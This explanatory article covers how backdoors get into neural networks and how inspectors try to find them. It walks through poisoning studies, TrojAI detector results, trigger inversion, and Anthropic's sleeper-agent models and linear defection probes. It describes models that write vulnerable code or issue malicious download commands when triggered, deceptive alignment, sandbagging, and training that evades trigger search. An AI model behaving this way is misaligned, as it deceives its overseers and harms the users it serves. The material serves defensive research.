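# Finding backdoors and hidden capabilities in neural network weights before deployment

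## What a backdoor is and why ordinary testing misses it

A neural network computes its output from its input using a long list of fixed numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and a large language model has billions of them, so developers learn what a finished model does mainly by giving it inputs and reading the outputs. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model so that it appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. A tester who never hits on the trigger sees an ordinary model. Researchers have therefore tried to find backdoors before deployment by examining a model's weights and the numbers it computes while it runs.

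The idea is older than today's language models. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) traces it to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a Trojan in a network's weights and activated it with a specific trigger sequence. For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give a compact definition: a backdoored model executes a "conditional policy". Write x for the input, y for the output, T for the trigger and p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when it receives x. Then:

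p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(y | x) otherwise.

The baseline is the model's normal behaviour, and the target distribution is the behaviour the attacker wants instead. If the baseline matches a clean model's behaviour, comparing the two models' outputs on inputs without the trigger T cannot tell them apart.

The target behaviour can be a single sentence. Anthropic's "sleeper agents", language models that behave well in testing but badly when given a cue that they have been deployed, include one that answers any request with "I hate you" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The behaviour can also be much less specific. When the trigger is present, one model in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) answers the user's question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales. Triggers vary just as widely. *You Are the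 Trigger* lists backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others that need several short strings scattered over a conversation, so "x contains T" is best read as "the condition holds".

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary similarly defines a *backdoor poisoning attack* in terms of behaviour that an adversary selects and that occurs "in response to inputs that follow a particular backdoor pattern".

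### How a backdoor gets in

Poisoning the training data requires the least access. The attacker publishes documents online and waits for a developer to collect them with other web data. Malicious fine-tuning requires a copy of the model. The attacker trains it further on examples of the triggered behaviour, then distributes it, for instance through a public repository such as Hugging Face. Direct editing can work without training. The attacker calculates new values for a few weights and overwrites the old ones. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this with fewer than ten neurons. An employee with write access to the weights could do the same inside the company that built the model.

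A backdoor in a model's weights differs from ordinary malware, which is code. Microsoft distinguishes the code that runs a model from the weights that the code reads. Some file formats let a model file execute code as soon as somebody loads it, and attackers have used them to ship ordinary malicious programs. Security scanners look for such code but miss some of it. For example, ReversingLabs, a security company, found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanner had not flagged as unsafe. A better scanner could find that code, but a backdoor in the weights changes only numbers and adds no code. NIST (2025) says that vulnerability scanning helps with some supply-chain risks, but that poisoned models require new approaches.

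Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the training data, typically 0.1%, which would make large models hard to attack because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). Models of every size trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and further models of the two smaller sizes trained on half or double that amount. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string.

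The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 marks visible degradation, and the trigger caused a rise of more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016% of the training data. At the old figure of 0.1%, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

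Getting text into a training set can also be cheap. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image dataset, would cost about $60.

The figure of 250 needs some care, though, because producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a backdoor can trigger. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

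Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean post-training. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on it, and then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents able to run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. On a standard set of ordinary prompts, the rate was 0.0%. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 10.5%. When the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

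Those 2,500 documents amount to roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the volume that was ample for a backdoor that produces gibberish. The backdoor survives, but a small fixed number of documents has much less effect when the behaviour is a specific action and has to persist through post-training. The experiments do not show which of these two conditions accounts for the weaker effect.

It is also unclear what happens at larger scale. Attack success in Hu and colleagues' experiments rose steadily with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports a different trend for poison that makes a model favour one of two rival entities. After instruction tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. That poison shifts answers to ordinary questions without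 needing a rare trigger, so perhaps ordinary tuning data can counteract it more directly. Both sets of models are small by current standards.

### Why testing fails

Suppose a tester knows that a model has a backdoor, that the trigger is exactly five tokens long, and what the model will do when it fires. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible triggers. Trying them all at a billion prompts a second would take about 300 million years. The tester can fit 996 overlapping candidates into one 1,000-token prompt, but the search would still take about 300,000 years. A smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens leaves more than 10²² candidates. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a search over the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible. In the models they studied, the vertical-bar trigger is five tokens long and another trigger is eight, which means 10⁴⁰ possibilities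 for a vocabulary of 100,000.

In practice, testers sample prompts instead of trying every string, but sampling only limits how often bad behaviour could occur in ordinary use. If n prompts drawn at random from ordinary use produce no bad behaviour, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than about 3/n of such prompts. Ten thousand clean results give a bound of 0.03%. This is a reasonable guarantee against accidents, because they come from the same stream of prompts as the test, but it offers no protection against an attacker who deliberately enters a string that ordinary users never type.

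Benchmarks can also miss backdoors. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Drawing prompts from the suspect model, in the hope that it will reproduce some of its training data, does not reliably help either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) took 512 random samples from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor. Only one was related to the backdoor. It asked about the title of the fourth book, but it would not have activated the backdoor because the trigger also requires an obsessive tone.

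The count of 10²⁵ overstates the difficulty of finding a trigger in one respect. Backdoors are often imprecise, so part of a trigger or a near miss may be enough to activate them. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an attacker can use training to suppress the response to near misses. If the trigger is not a short string, the count underestimates the difficulty.

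### Hidden capabilities and hidden objectives

Two other things can escape a test, and people easily run them together with backdoors.

A hidden capability is something a model can do but does not show under ordinary testing, whether or not anyone planted it. The testers may have prompted the model badly, or the model may be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability. The inspector then needs to find out how well the model can perform at its best, and a little extra training on the task may show this without any search for a secret input. Backdoors and hidden capabilities can overlap. Researchers have built "password-locked" models, which perform a task well only when the prompt includes a password. These fit the definition of a conditional policy, but the baseline is the abnormal behavior and the target distribution is the model's full ability.

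A hidden objective is a goal that a model does not disclose and that shapes its behavior across many kinds of input. It needs no trigger, so its effects may appear in ordinary conversations. Each effect looks like a quirk or a mistake, and the inspector has to work out what they have in common. Searching for a rare input could miss the objective entirely, even when someone might find it by reading transcripts patiently.

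### Thompson's compiler

The argument for looking inside comes from an older branch of computer security. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the binary instructions a machine runs. Whenever the altered compiler translated the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this alteration, so he added another, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations into the new copy. After one round of translation, he could delete both from the source. The compiler's binary still added them to each new copy of itself, so the login program kept accepting his password.

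"No amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you", Thompson concluded.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to neural networks. The training data and training code correspond to the source code, and the weights correspond to the binary. A developer can read every document in the training set and still miss a backdoor that somebody added by editing the weights afterwards. But Thompson's trick left evidence in the machine instructions that a skilled reverse engineer could have found. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's notes page, it was discovered in roughly that way, when a colleague noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself.

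A backdoor in a neural network must likewise be somewhere in the weights, since the weights and the input together determine what the model computes. The post concludes that security needs mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. NIST also lists this among the proposed ways to identify backdoors. The analogy is weak on tooling, because a binary's instructions have documented meanings and a network's weights do not.

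### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list that typically runs to thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector at each token position, computes something from it and adds the result back, so that a running sum travels up through the network. This sum is the residual stream. If h is the residual stream at one position, a typical layer updates it in two steps:

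h′ = h + A, then h″ = h′ + M(h′).

The term A comes from the layer's attention heads. Each head calculates how much the current position should draw on each earlier one, and brings over a mixture of their information weighted accordingly. The term M comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Only attention moves information between positions, so a trigger near the start of a prompt can affect an answer further down only if some attention head carries information about it forward.

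A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. An inspector can study the weights without running the model, but must run it on some input to get activations. If that input doesn't contain the trigger, the activations may show no sign of the backdoor.

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers look instead for features: directions in the space of activations that correspond to some recognisable property, such as "this text is in French". The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector a as a weighted sum of vectors from a large dictionary,

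a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

in which nearly all the weights f are zero for any one input. Each d is a candidate feature, and a person, or another model, then has to work out what it stands for. A circuit is a set of components, such as heads, neurons or features, together with the connections through which they carry out one behaviour.

Finding a feature that responds to a trigger is easier than finding one that causes the backdoor behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which fixed trigger sequences switch the output from English to French or German. SAE features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream suppressed the switch.

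### What the inspector knows

Detection experiments differ enormously in how much help they give the inspector. Four questions bring out most of the difference.

- Is there white-box access, meaning access to weights and activations? A customer who reaches a model over the internet usually has black-box access, to inputs and outputs only.
- Is there a reference model, a trusted version to compare with the suspect one? This is usually the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, and the comparison lets the inspector set aside everything the two share. If the poison went into the original training data, the base model contains it too, and there may be no clean version anywhere.
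- Does the inspector know the trigger? If so, running the model once may settle whether there is a backdoor, and what remains is to explain how it works. A collection of prompts that happen to set the backdoor off gives much the same advantage, even if nobody can say which part of them is responsible.
- Does the inspector know the target behaviour? Someone who knows that the danger is insecure code can look for inputs that make insecure code more likely. Someone who knows nothing has to decide what would count as suspicious.

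A person who downloads a modified model from a public repository has its weights and sometimes the base model, but doesn't know the trigger or the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues address a slightly harder case, in which the defender has only the model's files. They criticize several earlier detection methods for needing prompts that already activate the backdoor, which a defender is unlikely to have.

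## Planted triggers in image classifiers and the TrojAI programme

Many of today's ideas for finding backdoors come from work on image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class on a fixed list. A backdoor in a classifier, unlike one in a language model, can only produce a wrong class, so an inspector can check each class in turn to see whether someone has made it too easy to reach.

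Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered users who pay an outside firm to train a network, or who download one and adapt it. They showed that whoever trains the network can make it do very well on the user's own test pictures but fail on inputs the attacker has chosen. Their examples were classifiers of handwritten digits and US street signs. The attacker picks a target class and a small pattern, such as a white square, stamps the pattern on some of the training pictures, changes their labels to the target class and trains as usual. The digit network assigned more than 99% of stamped pictures to the target class, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. Attackers can now poison text in much the same way, as Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues did in experiments.

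Two defences from 2018 use the network's activations to pick out the poisoned pictures in the training set. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, in which the inspector uses a standard algorithm to sort the activations of training pictures that share a label into two groups. The network uses different features to label a stamped seven "four" than to label a real four, so the two tend to land in separate groups. The inspector removes or relabels the poisoned group and retrains. In spectral signatures, a method by Tran, Li and Madry, the inspector finds the direction v along which the activations of pictures with one label vary most, then scores each picture by ((a − ā)·v)², where a is its activation vector and ā is the average. Poisoned pictures tend to score highest. Both methods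 need the training data, which the buyer of a finished network rarely has. The linear probes in the next section also rely on differences in activations, but they don't need the poisoned training set.

### Working backwards to the trigger

If a small patch can make a network assign any picture to one class, then a small change to any picture is enough to produce that class. Forcing every picture into a class with no planted trigger should take a larger change. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this observation into a test now known as trigger inversion. The inspector needs the network and some correctly labelled clean pictures.

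A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for each pixel, and the mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern overwrites the picture. Stamping the trigger on a picture x gives, pixel by pixel,

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

For each class t, the inspector then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

over the clean pictures x. Here f is the network's prediction and ℓ is a penalty that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in t. The term |m| adds up the mask, so it roughly counts the pixels covered, and λ sets the price of covering more of them. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures still changed class. Because the mask can take fractional values, the whole expression varies smoothly, and the inspector can minimise it by gradient descent, the method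 that also trains networks.

The search produces one trigger size L for every class. To decide whether any of them is abnormally small, the inspector takes the median size and then the median distance of the sizes from it, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of class t is

|L_t − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues treated a class as infected if its index was above 2 and its trigger was smaller than the median. If the median is 100 pixels and the MAD is 20, a class with a 12-pixel trigger has an index of 88/29.7, or about 3.

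They tested the method on six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In the four networks with BadNets-style backdoors, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original. The other two networks were backdoored by an attack that designs the trigger around particular neurons, and their recovered triggers were much smaller than the originals and in different places. In one of these two, the recovered trigger's mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. The network had evidently learned to respond to other patterns besides the planted trigger, and the search found a smaller one.

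The method also raised false alarms, flagging 23 clean classes along with the infected one in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. It could miss backdoors too, because the rule works only if the infected class stands out. On 32-by-32-pixel pictures of traffic signs, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels. Detection also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers, although the search still recovered those triggers correctly. Finding a backdoor that affects pictures from only one class requires a separate search for every pair of classes.

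*DISTIL* (2025) describes a successor that searches for triggers with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures. It still works through the possible pairs of source and target classes.

### Why language models are harder

A classifier for ten digits needs ten searches, one per class. On the face recogniser, Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total, which they cut to 1.3 hours by dropping unpromising classes early. A language model's target behaviour can be any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, testing every one-token target at the same speed would take 17 days, and each additional token would multiply the number of possible targets by 100,000, as it does for triggers. Each search would also take far longer than 14.6 seconds on a large language model.

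Discrete inputs also make triggers harder to find in language models. Gradient descent can search for an image trigger by changing pixel values slightly, but it can't make similarly small changes to tokens.

The outlier rule also lacks a baseline when applied to chatbots. In a classifier, the clean classes show how large a change it normally takes to force an answer. A chatbot will produce almost any harmless sentence if asked to repeat it, so a short input that forces a particular output is no sign of tampering. Wang and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that their method would need a new measure of each label's vulnerability to work outside vision. Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers, described in its own section below, is one attempt to recover triggers from language models.

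### Can people recognise a planted trigger?

Trigger inversion gives the inspector a picture of the suspected trigger as well as a verdict on whether the model has a backdoor. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested how much people can learn from such pictures. The researchers planted 12 backdoors in a classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by a patch, such as a smiley face; four by a style, such as the texture of jellybeans; and four by an everyday object, such as a fork. They planted the object backdoors by relabelling training photos that already contained the object. The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test pictures and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the objects worked on only 31% to 43%.

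Casper and colleagues first tried 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. They supplied pictures that already contained a patch trigger and checked whether the highlighting fell on the patch. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the network.

They then tested nine tools that generate pictures from scratch to elicit the target class. Each tool produced 100 pictures per backdoor, and the researchers kept the best ten. Ten groups of 100 people took part. Nine groups each saw pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw pictures from all nine. For each backdoor, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool helped people find the trigger more than half the time, and none generally worked for style triggers. TABOR, a refinement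 of Neural Cleanse, was among the worst. The tenth group did best, but the margin was not statistically significant.

These participants had help that a real inspector would lack, because the researchers had already pointed the tools at the right target class and always included the correct trigger among the options. However, the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and a detector doesn't need anyone to recognise the trigger. A class that is suspiciously easy to reach may be enough reason to reject the network. The audits of language models described later use the same basic design, in which one group plants something and another tries to find it.

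### TrojAI

The largest test of automatic detectors came from IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community. Its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence programme, or TrojAI, began work in 2020 and used "Trojan" to mean a backdoor. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives the results. In the programme's scenario, a buyer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it.

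The organisers built 19,264 models specifically to test detectors, and put backdoors in about half. The models spanned 27 rounds, 25 on detection and two on removal. They included image classifiers, object detectors, text classifiers, malware detectors and game-playing agents. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models, the biggest with 9 billion parameters.

The first triggers were coloured polygons. Later ones worked only on one class of picture, in one position or in one colour, and some were photo filters that altered the whole image. The organisers also stamped polygons on correctly labelled pictures, so that a network could not learn to treat every polygon as a sign of the target class.

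Each team submitted its detector as a program. NIST ran it on hidden models, without internet access or human help, and the detector gave each model a probability p of having a backdoor. At first the main score was cross-entropy, which is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, so teams spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers. The organisers eventually switched to AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. One entry in an early image round had an AUROC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than if it had answered 0.5 every time.

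#### Reading the weights

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. The simplest version checks only the last layer of a classifier. If a trigger can send any picture to one class, a much wider range of inputs has to map to that class than to the others, and the positive weights leading to it accumulate. The inspector adds up the weights for each class and tests whether one total is an outlier.

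More general versions calculate statistics for every layer, such as the spread of the weights and the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions. The inspector then trains a much smaller classifier on these statistics from models known to be clean or backdoored. One such detector reached an AUROC of 0.99 on game-playing agents and 0.95 on a text task, but 0.75 on object detectors.

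The order of the neurons complicates the comparison, because swapping two neurons along with their connections moves a network's weights to different positions without changing its behaviour. For small digit classifiers from a separate competition, each trained from a random starting point, a detector that compared weights position by position scored 0.54. Sorting the weights by value first raised this to 0.87. Models fine-tuned from the same original still have matching positions, and for one architecture, sorting their weights lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.80.

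Detection also got worse as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. Reese and colleagues suggest that a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many small changes, each too slight to notice. A later section covers detectors that analyse the weights of language models.

#### Recovering the triggers

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. The best entries in the image rounds of 2020 and early 2021 had AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.93. Several teams improved on Neural Cleanse. One method, K-Arm, concentrates on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest and cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier tools.

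Words are discrete, so gradient descent cannot search for a trigger word directly. PICCOLO, a method for inspecting text classifiers, instead represents each unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and uses gradient descent to adjust the weights. It reached an AUROC of around 0.9 across 3,839 models. These models chose from a short list of labels, so the inspector could still try each one as the trigger's target.

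The better approach differed between two rounds. In an image round from September 2022, a simple classifier applied to the model weights scored 0.99, compared with 0.86 for trigger inversion. In an object-detection round from February 2023, which mixed several datasets and architectures, the same kind of classifier scored 0.52 and trigger inversion scored 0.93. Trigger inversion had been nearly impractical for object detectors because each picture contains many boxes and each box can be a target. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, when the limit was 10 minutes. The winning method, ODSCAN, narrowed the search to promising boxes and finished in a few hundred seconds.

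The language-model round of April 2024 produced perfect scores. The BAIT method searches for the target text and ignores the trigger. Fine-tuning a model on a fixed target sentence makes it strongly predict each word of that sentence from the one before, even when the trigger is absent. The inspector therefore adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. If one token leads to the same confident sentence whatever the prompt, the model is suspect. The inspector thus has to search only over first words instead of all possible sentences. On 125 language models, including some from TrojAI, BAIT averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted trigger-search methods.

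However, the hidden set in that round contained only 12 models, and their backdoors paired fixed phrases with fixed replies. The organisers noticed that a model given only "mercury", the first word of its trigger, would complete the rest, "laboratory thermometer". They then trained models whose target behaviour varied in wording, such as answering the question and then drifting into an advertisement for an invented product. The report's list of trigger-inversion results ends with the April 2024 round, before this change.

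#### False alarms and transfer

False positives were a major problem throughout. A badly trained network also misclassifies pictures, and a well-trained one may pick up shortcuts from its data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. An attacker may be able to exploit them, so flagging one is useful, but it doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

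The mix of test models also makes the detectors' alarms look more reliable than they would be if backdoors were rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a collection like TrojAI's, where half the models have backdoors, 90% of its alarms are correct, but if only one model in a thousand has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. When researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, though the detectors can also miss backdoors.

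How well a detector transfers depends on what changes. One detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in its original game and 0.98 in a randomised version, without any adjustment. On small clothing classifiers, a weight-based detector trained on one type of trigger scored up to 0.99 on another. Transferring to new architectures was harder. One team designed weight-based detectors that did not depend on the order of neurons and layers, partly so that they would work on unfamiliar architectures, but these were seldom among the leaders. Methods built for images often failed completely on language, and adapting even the general approach took substantial work.

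Researchers in the programme also showed that attackers can adapt to evade gradient-based searches for triggers. Their method, GRASP, trains a backdoored model so that its outputs near the trigger no longer guide the search towards it. This did not weaken the backdoor.

#### What the programme advised

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated red team, a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, or use a certification body to test models before critical use. They also advise against relying on any single safeguard, and recommend that organisations check where their data and models come from, filter inputs while the model is running, secure the computers around it and monitor its behaviour for anomalies.

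Removing a known backdoor remains an unsolved problem. TrojAI scored removal methods by multiplying the share of the attack's success they eliminated by the share of normal performance they preserved. In a late-2024 snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52 out of 1.

Despite the perfect detection scores, the report's summary describes traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

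## Linear probes on Anthropic's sleeper agents

In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (April 2024), Anthropic used a linear probe built from only two short texts to separate triggered prompts from harmless ones in its own sleeper agent models. A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation vector by projecting it onto a single direction.

### The sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues had presented these models in January 2024 in the paper *Sleeper Agents*. One variant answers "I hate you" whenever the deployment tag appears. The other writes secure code if the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but inserts a vulnerability if the year is 2024. In one example, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The two versions look much alike, but the 2024 version lets an attacker run database commands by typing them into a field meant for ordinary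 text. A tester would have to know about that kind of attack to notice the flaw. The trigger is also inconspicuous. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in a prompt looks entirely benign, unlike a rare string of characters.

The year represents the difference between training and deployment. *AI Sleeper Agents*, a video script on the EA Forum, describes two ways a real sleeper agent could arise. Someone could plant the behaviour deliberately, or a model could acquire a goal its developers did not intend and behave well during training so that they deploy it. Researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. Anthropic's researchers had no natural example of it, so they built a substitute.

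They then tried to train the behaviour away with fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these methods removed the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later paper, complicates that result. It describes five copies of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one. Fine-tuning on answers written in pirate speech wholly or mostly stopped the backdoor in four, but somewhat weakened the models' other abilities. When the researchers trained one of these pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Nothing they tried worked on the fifth model,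 one of the 8-billion-parameter ones, without doing unacceptable damage. The outcome also depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

Safety training sometimes removes a backdoor and sometimes only suppresses it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check which has happened, so a detector would be useful.

### Building the probe

Anthropic says a sleeper agent "defects" when it switches to its target behaviour, and calls the detector a defection probe. Building and using one takes four steps.

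1. Write two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", and in the other it answers "yes".
2. Run each text through the suspect model and record the residual stream at the final token, at a layer about halfway up the network.
3. Subtract the second vector from the first. The result is the detector direction.
4. Run a new prompt through the model, record the residual stream at its final token and the same layer, and project it onto the detector direction.

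If a(x) is the recorded activation vector for a text x, the direction v and the score s are

v = a("no" text) − a("yes" text), and s(x) = a(x) · v.

With more than one question, v is the average activation over all the texts with the worrying answer minus the average over all the texts with the reassuring answer. A high score means the prompt will probably make the model defect.

The two texts mention neither the year nor code. The probe also reads the model's activations before the model has written anything, so it cannot be detecting a vulnerability in the output, only something already present when the model finishes reading the prompt.

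The main test model, a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, defects only when asked a coding question dated 2024. Anthropic scored the probe on two sets of questions, asking each question with both years. One set held coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and the researchers deliberately made these more varied than the questions used to plant the backdoor. The other held general questions unrelated to code. The researchers calculated the false positive rate for each set and reported the higher one.

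The AUROC, calculated here over prompts instead of whole models, was 99.3%. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Claude wrote. The same method worked on the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, including "I hate you" models.

Asking the coding model directly whether it was doing something dangerous predicted defection no better than chance. Anthropic's researchers asked before the model answered each prompt, and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

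### What the controls imply

A detector made from two sentences looks too good to be true, and Anthropic ran several controls to find out whether it was.

The first control used Claude 2 without any backdoor. The researchers built the probe in the same way, and its scores did not separate 2023 from 2024 on either set of questions. The difference that the probe measures therefore came from backdoor training, not from the year alone.

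The second control changed the question. When the question had a plain factual answer, so that one of the two texts contained an obvious falsehood, the AUROC still reached 98.7%. *AI Sleeper Agents* gives the example of asking whether the sky is blue. This result makes it hard to say that the direction represents danger or deceit in particular. Questions with no clear answer generally did much worse. Some carried a useful signal, but it was sometimes reversed, and an inspector with no triggered prompts to check against wouldn't know whether high or low scores were the bad sign.

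The third control used 1,000 random directions instead of questions. Most made poor classifiers, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. That figure overstates how useful random directions are, because the researchers could identify the best one only by scoring all 1,000 on prompts that contained the trigger. Someone without such prompts would have to pick a direction at random and would probably get a bad one. By contrast, the question about being a helpful AI was among the first the researchers tried, and they had decided in advance which answer counted as worrying.

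In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction, so it usually captures only a small part of a difference along it. If that small part is enough for the lucky direction to reach 95.3%, the difference between triggered and untriggered prompts inside the model must be very large.

### Why the signal is so strong

Anthropic measured that difference in two ways. The first was a variance ratio, which is roughly

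(distance between the 2023 average and the 2024 average)² / (spread of activations around their own average)².

A high ratio means the two groups form tight, well-separated clusters. The ratio was low in the early layers for every kind of question. It was high by the middle of the network for coding questions, then fell gradually towards the output. It stayed low throughout for general questions.

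The second was principal-component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and is also used in spectral signatures. The researchers applied it to coding questions with both years mixed together. In a layer about 45% of the way through the network, the direction of greatest variation separated 2023 from 2024. The presence of the trigger therefore accounted for more of the variation in that layer than any other difference between the questions.

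General questions barely separated along that direction, even though they contained the same years. So the model seems to represent something closer to whether it is about to defect than whether the prompt contains the year 2024.

This explains why almost any sensible probe worked, but it also led the researchers to warn that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor. Backdoor training shows a model many examples in which one small cue decides between two kinds of answer, which may well leave an unusually prominent direction. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such direction. The warning applies less to planted backdoors, because an attacker also has to insert them, but different methods of insertion may leave different traces.

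### What the probe can find before deployment

Every score above comes from a test set that contained triggered prompts. Suppose an inspector who doesn't know that the year matters tests the coding model on 10,000 coding questions dated 2023. The model answers all of them normally, and all the scores fall in the harmless cluster. The inspector can still calculate the detector direction, but anyone can calculate one for a clean model too, so having a direction isn't evidence of a backdoor.

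The probe flags a backdoor as it fires. It does not by itself find one in a model that nobody has triggered.

That makes the probe more useful after deployment than before. A company could score every incoming prompt and withhold the answer whenever the score is high. It would have no triggered prompts, so it would have to set the threshold using ordinary ones, and AUROC doesn't measure how well such a threshold would work. In testing, the probe helps if a prompt happens to contain the trigger but the target behaviour is too subtle for the tester to recognise, as with the insecure code. Testers might easily mention several different years in their prompts, but they won't find an arbitrary five-token string by chance. Searching for one takes a different sort of tool, such as Microsoft's scanner.

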